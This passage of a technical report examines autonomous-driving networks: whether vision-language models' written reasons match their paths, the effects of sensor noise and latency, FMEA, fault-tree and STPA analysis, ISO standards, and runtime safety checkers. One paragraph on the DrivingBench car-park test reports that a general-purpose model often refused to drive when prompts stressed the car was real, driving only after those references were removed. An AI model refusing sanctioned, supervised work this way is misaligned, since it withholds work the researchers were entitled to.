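*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports a different result for Alpamayo 1.5, whose text often failed to match its actions, although editing the text did change what the car did. Orion showed the opposite pattern. Its text matched its actions well but had no causal effect on them, which fits its architecture because the planner does not receive the text.

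The disagreement over Alpamayo 1.5 may partly come from the type of test. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the *VLADriveBench* experiments ran in CARLA, where a small effect on each plan can add up over a drive. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. For now, the safest assumption is that Alpamayo's written reasons have a weak and uncertain influence on its path.

### What sensor noise does to reasons and paths

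In the main experiment of *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj damaged Alpamayo R1's camera images in eight ways: four levels of noise, two of fog, and darker and brighter lighting. They made 15,968 comparisons between the model's results on damaged and clean images. The model's written reason changed in 5,443 of them, counting even a single different word as a change. The paths differed by 21.8 metres on average when the reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

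These distances are less alarming than they sound, because the study's formula combines the gaps at all 64 waypoints of a 6.4-second path, as the square root of the summed squares. If every waypoint moves by 2.7 metres, the result is √64 × 2.7 = 21.6 metres. A result of 4.1 metres corresponds to about half a metre per waypoint. Even under the heaviest noise, the average error relative to the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

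Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between reasons and paths is a correlation. Noise can damage the visual features that both depend on, so the reasons and paths may both change without one affecting the other. In darkness, 39% of the reasons changed, but the average path error rose by only 0.05 metres, which could be due to chance.

The changed reasons could still endanger anyone who relies on them. In one example, the model produced an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead when given the clean image. With heavy noise, its output was that nothing needed attention and the car should continue in its lane. The wording was just as confident, so a reader would have had no hint that the camera was faulty.

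### Training a model to ask "what if?"

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether an accident would have occurred if a car had not pulled out. Some developers train driving models to reason this way, hoping they will learn what causes danger. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether this works.

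Five vision-language models, fine-tuned on accident videos, had to decide whether the car should stop, slow down or keep its speed. One version wrote a counterfactual explanation before deciding, and the other decided without one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model with the largest shift.

| Measure | Without counterfactual reasoning (%) | With counterfactual reasoning (%) |
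|---|---|---|
| Correct when the car should stop | 21.7 | 45.7 |
| Correct when the car should slow down | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Correct when the car should keep its speed | 59.3 | 45.1 |
| Unnecessary stopping or slowing in normal driving | 25.0 | 69.0 |
| Decisions that change when the cause of the accident is hidden | 45.7 | 52.4 |
| Decisions that change when an irrelevant object is hidden | 45.7 | 54.6 |
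| Decisions that change when part of the background is hidden | 45.8 | 51.9 |

The model became more cautious whether or not there was danger. Hiding an irrelevant object changed its decisions as often as hiding the object that caused the accident, so it did not single out the cause, whereas human participants changed their decisions mainly when the real cause was hidden. The image regions linked to the model's decision overlapped no better with the object that caused the accident (17.5% against 17.4%). Reinforcement learning did not remove the shift towards caution.

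Because the two versions differ only in the counterfactual step, the comparison shows that training with this step caused the shift, but the reason is less clear. Oh and Lee suggest that the model learned a shortcut through language. Their own test contradicts a simple version of this idea, in which alarming words trigger braking. When they added text about a hazard to videos of normal driving, the model braked unnecessarily in 72.3% of cases, but with harmless text it did so in 78.8%. The model seems to react to added text in general.

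A model that rarely steers can still have a low average error on nuScenes, because most of the driving there is straight ahead. Oh and Lee compared path-planning models trained with and without an existing set of counterfactual data, using nuScenes scenes in which the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways. Without the counterfactual data, 18.9% of the plans also moved that far, and with it 5.6% did.

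### How far a car travels during a delay

Every driving network has some delay, with or without a language model. The car keeps moving while the network computes, so each command is based on an image that is already out of date. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, give the stopping distance as

stopping distance = v² / (2a) + v × L,

where v is the speed, a the maximum braking and L the delay. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. The table assumes braking of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its last column shows what happens if an obstacle becomes visible 20 metres ahead.

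| Delay (ms) | Distance before braking starts (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Result with an obstacle at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 15.2 | Stops in time |
| 150 | 2.1 | 15.9 | Stops in time |
| 500 | 6.9 | 20.7 | Hits it at 11 km/h |
| 941.5 | 13.1 | 26.9 | Hits it at 35 km/h |

Language models can have far longer delays. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a single data-centre graphics card. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in 8 seconds, so this setup was too slow to drive at normal speed.

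Ling and colleagues measured 1,397 milliseconds per frame for SimLingo and 550 with BLUE, which skips the text in most frames. These figures probably include the simulator's computing time, because they match the speed of the whole test. HiP-AD, which has no language model, took 800 milliseconds in the same comparison, so text is only one source of delay.

Closed-loop scores usually don't reflect the effects of this delay. Bench2Drive's standard protocol pauses the simulation until the model finishes computing, so a model loses no points for taking a second per plan.

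### Two experiments with added delay

Weng and Yun added delays to a small network that turns one camera image and the car's speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. They drove it on four CARLA routes with three levels of traffic, or 12 drives for each setting. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, several versions of the network completed 92% to 100% of their drives and collided in 0% to 25%. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply and the car began to complete fewer drives. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most one drive in 12 and collided in 83% to 100% of drives.

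Using smaller images is a common way to reduce delay, but when Weng and Yun shrank the images to three-quarters of their width and height, the car ran more red lights, probably because traffic lights are so small in the image. Using the full resolution only near traffic lights cut violations from 42 to 15.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer delays on a network without a language model. The network's slow part is a large video model trained to predict how the scene will develop, and a smaller planner uses that model's features to produce a path. The table shows its results on Bench2Drive when the simulated world keeps moving during the delay.

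| Added delay (ms) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.30 ± 0.32 | 56.36 ± 0.79 |
| 100 | 75.62 ± 0.58 | 52.12 ± 1.14 |
| 500 | 50.24 ± 1.66 | 16.67 ± 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 11.32 ± 0.50 | 0.91 ± 0.45 |

SWIFT's planner takes 109.9 milliseconds per decision, so 75.6 is a more realistic score than the headline 80.3. The slow video model takes 941.5 milliseconds per update. If the car had to wait for that update before every decision, its score would probably be close to the one in the last row.

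Both experiments show cause, because the researchers changed the delay and kept the network the same. But the small network failed almost completely at 200 milliseconds, while SWIFT still had a driving score of 50 at 500. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **How often commands arrive.** From 100 milliseconds upwards, Weng and Yun increased the time between commands along with the delay. With both at 200 milliseconds, a pedestrian who appears just after an image can go unanswered for up to 400 milliseconds.
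- **What the network outputs.** The small network outputs commands for the current moment, and the car holds the old command until a new one takes effect. SWIFT plans a path for the next four seconds, which a controller tracks. This may make its commands less sensitive to small timing errors.
- **What the score counts.** Weng and Yun counted collisions and completed routes. The driving score gives partial credit for a route with a collision, and SWIFT's success rate at 500 milliseconds was only 17%.
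- **Which delays the researchers chose.** Wang and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so SWIFT's performance may also have dropped suddenly somewhere in that range.

The results also come from different routes and traffic, so we can't use one model's test to set a safe delay limit for a car running another model. 150 milliseconds is not a general threshold.

### General-purpose models in a real car

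In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) tested an extreme case of delay by letting general-purpose AI models, which had probably had no special training in driving, control a Toyota Corolla in a car park. The course was 127 metres long and marked with cones, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model could request camera images, set the steering and speed for 5 to 60 seconds, or stop the car. The car kept following its current command while the model prepared the next one.

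Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. The table shows the best attempt and the median time between a model's previous request and its next driving command.

| Model | Best progress (%) | Median time before a command (s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5.4 |

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. A person could drive the same course in well under a minute. The car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the latest image by the time a command took effect. At 50 km/h, it would travel 68 metres during a delay of 4.9 seconds.

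Claude Fable 5.1 mostly let each command run out and kept the car still while it prepared the next. This avoided driving on old images but made steering harder, because the wheel turned more slowly when the car started from rest. In its best attempt, it requested a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image. The turn was not sharp enough, and the attempt ended when the safety driver braked with the car pointing at a traffic island.

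Delay was not the only problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as quick as GPT-6 Astra but never got past the first corner. In 8 of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Written reasoning again did not lead to the right action. After one attempt, Sol correctly wrote that it should ignore the cones' colours, then drove straight on again and failed at the same place.

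During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive when the prompt or software emphasised that the car was real. Assurances about safety did not help, but the model drove after Ramabadran and colleagues removed most references to the physical stakes.

The ranking is tentative because each model had only one independent trial and ran in its own software. The test also provides little evidence about specialised driving models, which are smaller and are trained on driving data.

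### Pairing a slow model with a fast planner

A driving network can avoid waiting for a large model by running it in the background while a smaller planner combines the large model's latest finished results with the newest camera image. In SteerVLA, however, the second model waits for a new instruction at every step.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that some earlier systems ran the language model at every other time step and repeated the last command in between, so half of their commands did not use the newest image. In the paper's own design, a language model with 7 billion parameters updates a store of features at a low rate. A small planner reads this store and the current image at every step, which takes 32 milliseconds. In training, the stored features are out of date by random amounts, so the planner learns to work with old information.

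*AutoMoT* (2026) reports a similar saving. Refreshing the language model's features for every plan took 117.3 milliseconds per step, while reusing stored features took 37.0, and plan quality hardly changed.

On Bench2Drive, SWIFT's planner uses stored features that are 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 to 26 metres in that time. Using features this old is workable because Wang and colleagues trained the video model to anticipate the next 2 seconds, and the planner also receives current images from all cameras.

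Wang and colleagues hid the current images from the planner in tests on NAVSIM to measure how much those images matter. They used a version of SWIFT without its separate path scorer.

| Age of stored features (s) | Score with current images | Score without current images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 1.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| 1.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| 2.0 | 89.4 | 83.8 |

The effect was larger in closed loop, where hiding the current images lowered the driving score by 10.8 points. Success in emergency braking scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. The planner was trained with current images, so removing them may exaggerate how much worse a planner trained without them would drive.

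These results may not carry over to written reasoning. SWIFT's stored features describe how the scene is likely to develop, but a sentence often describes only the moment the model began writing it. A note that the road ahead is under construction can stay useful for many seconds, while one that a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement may be wrong half a second later. A planner that gives the outdated note too much weight could fail to brake even though the newest image shows the pedestrian in the road.

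## How do safety analysts trace a hazard to a part of the network?

Safety analysts start with a hazard, such as a car leaving its lane, and look for the parts of the system that could cause it. They often have to do this while the system is still being planned, which lets engineers write requirements for those parts before the car drives. The researchers who measured the effects of delay worked in the other direction, changing one thing at a time in finished networks. The analysts' usual methods are older than deep learning and suit systems with clear boundaries between parts.

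### Parts, fault trees and control loops

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. For example, a camera could lose power, and then the car might not brake for a pedestrian. Standard guidewords, such as "missing value" and "incorrect value", help analysts avoid overlooking a type of failure.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from one unwanted event. Analysts ask which failures could combine to produce it. They connect these failures with logic gates, as the certification company UL explains. All the failures below an AND gate have to happen together, while any one below an OR gate is enough.

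Suppose a car hits a stopped van if its brakes fail, or if its camera and LiDAR both miss the van. The brakes fail in one of 100,000 such encounters, and each sensor misses the van in one of 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is about

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011.

But if half of the camera's misses happen in fog so thick that the LiDAR misses the van too, the probability rises to about 0.0005, more than 40 times as high.

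System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the car as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous in which situations, and why the controller might send them anyway. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses.

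The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Braking, for example, can be unsafe if the controller fails to command it when needed, commands it when the car should keep moving, commands it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

STPA can find accidents in which no component fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines at touchdown. Sensors on its legs gave false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, a car may steer straight at its route target point while its sensors, computer and controller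 all work normally.

### Why one box is not enough

Analysts can treat a whole driving network as a single part in any of these methods. The FMEA then has one row for it, the fault tree one node, and the control loop one controller. Analysts can establish this way that a wrong path is dangerous, but engineers can't determine what to change. "The network plans a wrong path" could describe a network that never detected the edge of the road, or one that detected it but lost its location by averaging the features. Better camera data might help the first network but would do little for the second.

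Splitting the network into parts only partly helps analysts trace a hazard. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysing parts separately works if they operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops. A jointly trained network breaks all of these conditions. Training shapes the encoder's features to suit the planner, so an analyst can't check a feature on its own against a correct value. The car's path also determines what its cameras record next, and this feedback loop is how small steering errors grow.

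*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj et al., 2025) adds that FMEA and FTA assume distinct failure states, whereas a network's errors are usually a matter of degree. A relay is either open or closed, but the 512 numbers that TransFuser passes to its planning decoder can all be slightly wrong. A network may also respond differently to the same object depending on the preceding frames.

They also argue that such networks have no clear causal chains, which is too strong. Analysts can trace causes inside a network, but they usually need experiments to do it. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, narrowed the cause of one bad path down to the steps between the bird's-eye-view features and the waypoints.

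### What the standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the framework for tracing hazards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power. Its Part 9 contains requirements for safety analyses and for analyzing failures that depend on each other. However, the standard does not cover a system's nominal performance, so it largely excludes cases where the camera works but the network misses pedestrians.

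ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough, even though nothing has broken. It gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and on what carmakers should do once the cars are on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to the other standards and concentrates on building a safety argument for the AI parts. According to Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), engineers have to trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors. They also have to justify their choice of AI technology, give each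 test case a pass/fail criterion, and report any conditions in which the system doesn't meet its requirements.

They must also analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. That condition lets a carmaker argue that a large network is too opaque to analyse part by part.

Hawkins gives an example of testable requirements for a camera system that detects stop signs. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use this limit and the car's braking distance to work out that the network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. It must also place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

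A requirement with clear numbers, such as detecting stop signs in 95% of the frames where they appear, can still allow dangerous behaviour. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a network can meet this requirement by detecting 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. The car may then run one stop sign in twenty. Analysts would need a second limit on the share of signs that the network misses completely.

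All three documents are current, but ISO is working on replacements:

- The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from December 2018, and ISO confirmed its software part in 2024. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Part 9 was at an earlier stage in March, when ISO closed comments on a working draft.
- The first edition of ISO 21448 dates from June 2022. ISO began a study of a working draft for its successor on 3 July 2026.
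- The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 dates from December 2024, and ISO lists it as due for revision. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full standard, ISO 8800, with Part 1 on definitions and Part 2 on general requirements.

### Priority numbers for parts of a network

HySAFE-AI adapts FMEA and FTA to driving networks. Pitale and colleagues first needed an architecture detailed enough to analyse, so they combined parts of GAIA-2 and GenAD, two models that generate video of how a street scene could develop.

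In this reference architecture, an encoder compresses the camera images. A latent denoiser predicts the scene's future by removing noise from the compressed features in several steps, similarly to how a diffusion planner removes noise from paths. Its backbone is a U-Net, a network that processes features at several resolutions, with attention layers that connect each frame to earlier ones. A decoder turns the predicted features into video, and a small planner turns features into waypoints. Text commands can influence the result.

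For each part, Pitale and colleagues matched failures of neural networks to ordinary FMEA guidewords. A hallucinated pedestrian is an "incorrect value", and an e-scooter that the network does not recognise because its training data are too old is a "missing value". They then ranked every failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), where a high detection rank means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

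risk priority number = S × O × D.

The table lists the eight failures in their analysis, with the measure they propose for each and the number they expect afterwards.

| Part | Failure | S × O × D | Proposed measure | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, quantized activations | Phantom obstacles | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Monitor adjusted for quantization | 63 |
| Attention across time | Wrong prediction of other road users' movement | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Consistency checks on paths | 63 |
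| Training data | No examples of new kinds of road user | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Continual collection of new data | 54 |
| Denoiser | Phantom obstacles | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | Uncertainty estimates | 54 |
| U-Net, quantized weights | Missed road boundaries in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Training that simulates quantization | 50 |
| Planner | Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Safety checks on paths | 50 |
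| Text input | Wrong action after an ambiguous command | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | Check of path against command | 50 |
| Training data | Biased predictions from faulty labels | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | Data cleaning | 40 |

Quantization means storing a network's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time. With 4 bits, a value between 0 and 1 has only 16 possible levels, about 0.067 apart. A faint signal of 0.03 rounds to 0, which could erase a road edge, while one of 0.04 rounds to 0.067, which could strengthen a false trace of an obstacle. With 8 bits the levels are only 0.004 apart, so one proposed measure is to keep 8 bits for the critical parts and use 4 bits elsewhere.

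Pitale and colleagues gave phantom obstacles from quantization a severity rank of 9 because the car might make an emergency manoeuvre. They based the occurrence rank of 7 on how often a car meets unfamiliar inputs, and the detection rank of 4 on how plausible the false objects can look. They explain their ranks only for the three highest-scoring failures, so it is unclear why they ranked impossible manoeuvres 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 3 for detection.

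### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The ranks only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ranks has no clear meaning. Products of 252 and 150 therefore don't show that phantom obstacles are 1.7 times as risky as impossible manoeuvres. The possible products are also unevenly spaced, with 1,000 followed by 900, 810 and 800.

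Small disagreements between experts can also reverse the order. If another team rated phantom obstacles one point easier to detect, their number would fall to 9 × 7 × 3 = 189. If the same team also rated impossible manoeuvres one point more frequent and one point harder to detect, their number would rise to 10 × 6 × 4 = 240, which would put them above phantom obstacles.

In a manufacturing example from Quality Digest, two very different failures both score 240. One can kill a customer but seldom escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3), while the other is a minor annoyance that inspectors rarely catch (3 × 8 × 10).

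The car industry has mostly stopped using this number. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, and its German counterpart replaced it in their joint handbook with a table of action priorities, which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook.

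HySAFE-AI's claimed improvements all come from the detection rank, which Pitale and colleagues lower to 1 in every row while leaving severity and occurrence unchanged. This cuts the risk score for phantom obstacles from 252 to 63 and the score for impossible manoeuvres from 150 to 50. However, a lower detection rank does not always lower a failure's action priority. In one of Quality Digest's examples, a failure with severity 7 and occurrence 8 keeps its high action priority even when better checks lower its detection rank from 8 to 2.

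Data cleaning and training with simulated quantization belong under the occurrence rank, not the detection rank, because they should make failures rarer. A detection rank of 1 also assumes that detection is almost certain. If the monitor for phantom obstacles only lowered that rank from 4 to 3, the risk priority number would be 189.

### The proposed monitors

The proposed design adds three parts around the network. A Policy Monitor estimates how uncertain the network is and whether its input differs from the training data. A Safety Evaluator checks each planned path against fixed rules and the laws of physics. An arbitration module then chooses the path with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks.

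The physics check should work well for impossible manoeuvres. A turn with a radius of 20 metres at 30 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 30²/20 = 45 metres per second squared, several times what ordinary tyres can provide. But braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is physically possible, so the Policy Monitor has to catch that mistake.

The monitors add an AND gate to the fault tree, because an error in the network now causes an accident only if a monitor also misses it. If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses one in 100 of these, one plan in a million is both unsafe and undetected. This again assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the network's errors. But the risk monitor that read UniAD's internal features received no sign of a bus that UniAD had failed to detect.

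Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors take computing time and could delay the car's response. The reductions in HySAFE-AI are expert estimates, although other researchers have tested safety checkers on driving models.

### From missed debris to a finer feature grid

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the parts within a modular end-to-end model. Its example is a highway system that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself but may ask the driver to take over. The paper divides the network into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. It also analyses the work done before the system drives, so leaving tunnel entrances out of a simulated training environment counts as an unsafe control action.

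One chain in their analysis leads from small obstacles on the road to the design of the perception network:

1. The hazards are that the car fails to keep its correct lane position or a safe distance from other road users.
2. The unsafe control action is to train the perception module in a way that leaves it poor at detecting small obstacles, such as debris or lost cargo.
3. The possible causes are too few examples in the training data, poor labels for small objects, and a network that cannot extract their features well.
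4. The requirements are a dedicated dataset with labelling standards, and an architecture that extracts features at several scales.

A coarse feature grid is a plausible reason for a network to miss a small, distant object. Suppose a camera has 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. A box half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about 5 pixels wide. If each cell of the final feature grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, a square box fills only 25 of a cell's 1,024 pixels, or about 2%. In a finer grid with cells of 8 by 8 pixels, it fills up to 39% of a cell. A network that uses both grids can find the box in the fine one and still use the coarse one for large vehicles and the layout of the road. At 120 km/h the car covers the 100 metres in 3 seconds, so the network needs to detect the box while it still looks small.

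The chain doesn't show which cause matters most. More examples of debris might solve the problem without a new network, or a finer grid might help even with the old data. Engineers could test this by training both architectures on both datasets and comparing the four results.

The requirement for multi-scale features also has no pass mark. A network could have several feature grids and still miss most of the debris. Following Hawkins's example, engineers could require the network to detect objects at least 30 centimetres high, at 100 metres, in a certain share of frames and encounters. Multi-scale features would then be one way to meet the requirement.

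Kou and colleagues also propose monitors for the car's motion, its perception and its planned path. Depending on the risk, the system would ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to another function or shut down. The case study shows only that analysts can use the framework to list hazards and requirements, although Kou and colleagues conclude that it validates the framework. Neither *UniSTPA* nor *HySAFE-AI* tests whether its requirements reduce failures, on the road or in simulation.

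### A worked trace from a lane departure to the route target point

UniSTPA includes misinterpreting navigation instructions at complex interchanges among its unsafe control actions. Kou and colleagues do not trace the causes of this action in their published scenarios, but the CARLA experiments on route target points make it possible to trace the causes of a related failure. The trace below is this report's own illustration, not part of a published safety analysis.

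| Step | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The car collides with an oncoming vehicle | Judgement |
| Hazard | The car leaves its lane in a turn | Judgement |
| Unsafe control action | The car steers into the turn too early, towards a route target point beyond the corner | Observation in CARLA |
| Cause in the network | The target point enters late, after the network has gathered its information about the road | Ablation, with limits |
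| Requirement | The planned path stays in the lane wherever the target point lies along the route | Not yet tested |

The controller in this trace is TFv5, the version of TransFuser++ whose GRU receives the target point at the end of the planning decoder. In STPA's terms, its command, the steering angle, comes too early, because the same angle would be safe a few metres later.

The evidence linking corner cutting to late injection comes from an ablation by Nguyen and colleagues. They removed the GRU and fed the point in earlier, which raised the driving score on long routes. But most of this gain came from fixing incoherent paths, and the driving score does not count lane departures in turns separately. The ablation therefore supports a link between late injection and bad paths in general, but the link to corner cutting is partly an inference.

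Testing a version that keeps the GRU but also feeds in the point early would make the link clearer. If early injection is what matters, this version should cut corners less often than TFv5. If it cuts them just as often, and removing the GRU stops the corner-cutting, the GRU is the more likely cause.

For the requirement, "stays in the lane" needs a number. A car 1.84 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.83 metres to spare on each side. In a tight turn the rear wheels run inside the front ones, so it seems reasonable to reserve about half of this margin for them. A testable requirement could then be:

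*In turns from towns absent from the training data, the planned path shall stay within 0.4 metres of the lane's centre when the target point is 5, 15 or 30 metres beyond the corner.*

Engineers would move only the target point along the correct route, keeping the images, LiDAR data and speed the same. If the predicted path bends towards each new position and leaves the lane, the target point is the cause. They would then repeat the turns in closed loop, where small errors can grow, and test several separately trained copies of each network.

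The number of test turns needed depends on the failure rate that engineers want to rule out. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 300 independent turns without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Completing 300 turns without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A 1% rate is far too high for a public road, since the car would leave its lane on almost one in ten trips with ten turns. To show a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 failure-free turns, which is realistic only in simulation.

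A network could meet the requirement by ignoring the target point altogether, so the tests should also include junctions where the car can go in more than one direction and has to follow the route. Some drives should start a metre off the lane's centre to check that the car returns, since a model with a weaker target-point shortcut may no longer steer back to its route.

### Links from judgement and links from experiments

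Expert judgement requires few resources and no finished network. It can also cover events that no dataset contains yet, such as a new type of vehicle. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison it cites, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. A longer list of scenarios is useful, but it doesn't show how often each would occur or whether the suggested change would prevent it.

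Experts can also draw a reasonable fault tree that is wrong. For a wall covered with a photograph of a road, they might put camera and LiDAR failures under an AND gate, because the photograph should fool only the camera. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ had both sensors and still failed in this scenario, so the AND gate did not match the trained network.

Experiments can expose such errors, but each one covers only a particular change, model and set of roads. They also take a lot of computation, because researchers have to train each version several times. Statistical links, such as the one Delcore found between a network's early outputs and risk, are easier to obtain. They help engineers decide where to attach an alarm, but they do not show that changing the stages that produce those outputs would make the car safer.

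Analysts can use judgement to decide which experiments to run first. ISO/PAS 8800 includes safety analysis based on test results, alongside other analysis techniques. HySAFE-AI's highest priority number, 252 for phantom obstacles, would be a good place to start. Its other row for phantom obstacles has 162, and the difference depends on the assumption that quantization makes them more frequent and harder to detect. Engineers could run the same network at full and reduced precision on the same recordings and count the phantom obstacles. If there were 3 per 10,000 frames at full precision and 9 at reduced precision, quantization would have tripled the rate on those recordings. A change in rank from 6 to 7 does not measure the size of that increase.

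## Can checks outside the network contain its failures?

HySAFE-AI only proposes its monitors, but engineers have put similar checks around other finished networks and tested them. These checks can stop many bad plans, though they work less well when they share the network's view of the road. A car that rejects plans without finding better ones may also never reach its destination.

| Arrangement | How it works | Typical weakness |
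|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Tests each plan against physical limits, safe distances and traffic laws | Can only protect against objects it knows about |
| Simpler backup planner | Takes over with a cautious plan, usually to slow down or stop | Stopping can be dangerous, for example in a fast lane |
| Learned monitor | Raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data | Unfamiliar scenes can be harmless, and familiar ones dangerous |
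| Second perception channel | Detects road users separately, ideally with different sensors | Both channels may miss the same object |

*Drive the Thoughts* lists learned monitors, including one that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar scene. This monitor could raise an alarm over a new advertisement on a bus, but it would miss a planner's misjudgment of a gap on an ordinary street. Delcore's risk predictor avoids part of this problem by estimating danger instead of unfamiliarity.

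### From a rejected plan to a stopped car

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, describe a highway system with a main planner, a backup planner and a separate monitor. It handles a bad plan in these steps:

1. Both planners send their plans to the monitor and to two identical selectors. The backup plan always brings the car to a stop.
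2. The monitor checks both plans against its own model of the surroundings. It also checks that the selectors received the plans correctly.
3. If the main plan passes, the selectors forward it to the steering, motor and brakes.
4. If the main plan fails, the selectors switch to the backup plan and the car makes a controlled stop.
5. If the backup plan fails too, or the monitor stops responding, the car carries out an emergency stop that it has stored in advance.

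The stored stop is a last resort because it can't adjust to anything that happens after the software computes it. Other backups keep the car moving. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback controller slows the car and follows the lane cautiously.

The checker in *AutoAgent0* shows what "passing" can mean in practice. It predicts where other road users will go and gives each plan a score:

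score = C × D × P × (5T + 5G + 2L) / 12.

C is 0 if the plan leads to a collision within the next few seconds, and D is 0 if it ends off the road. P is 0 if the car gets too close to hitting a pedestrian. T stands for time to collision, G for progress and L for lane keeping, each between 0 and 1. The checker accepts plans that score at least 0.43.

A plan with full progress and good lane keeping passes even if it fails the time-to-collision test for another car, because its score is (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.58. If it also fails on lane keeping, the score falls to 0.42 and the checker rejects it. A plan that passes therefore meets the chosen rules but may still be unsafe.

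### Objects that both the network and the checker miss

A checker that uses the network's object list has the same weakness as the risk monitor that received no information about the bus UniAD had missed. If the list omits a trailer parked across the lane, the checker will accept a plan to keep driving. Stricter distance rules would not help, because the checker cannot measure the distance to an object that is not on the list.

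Where a checker gets its information therefore matters. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main model also produces signals for validating paths. Neither post explains how much the layer relies on those signals, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the layer and the model might share.

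A second perception channel can detect the trailer if its errors are different. If two channels each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters and their misses are independent, both miss it in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one encounter in a million. If a tenth of one channel's misses are shared with the other, the shared misses alone have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Both channels now miss the obstacle about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often. Making each channel better at what only it misses would hardly change this figure.

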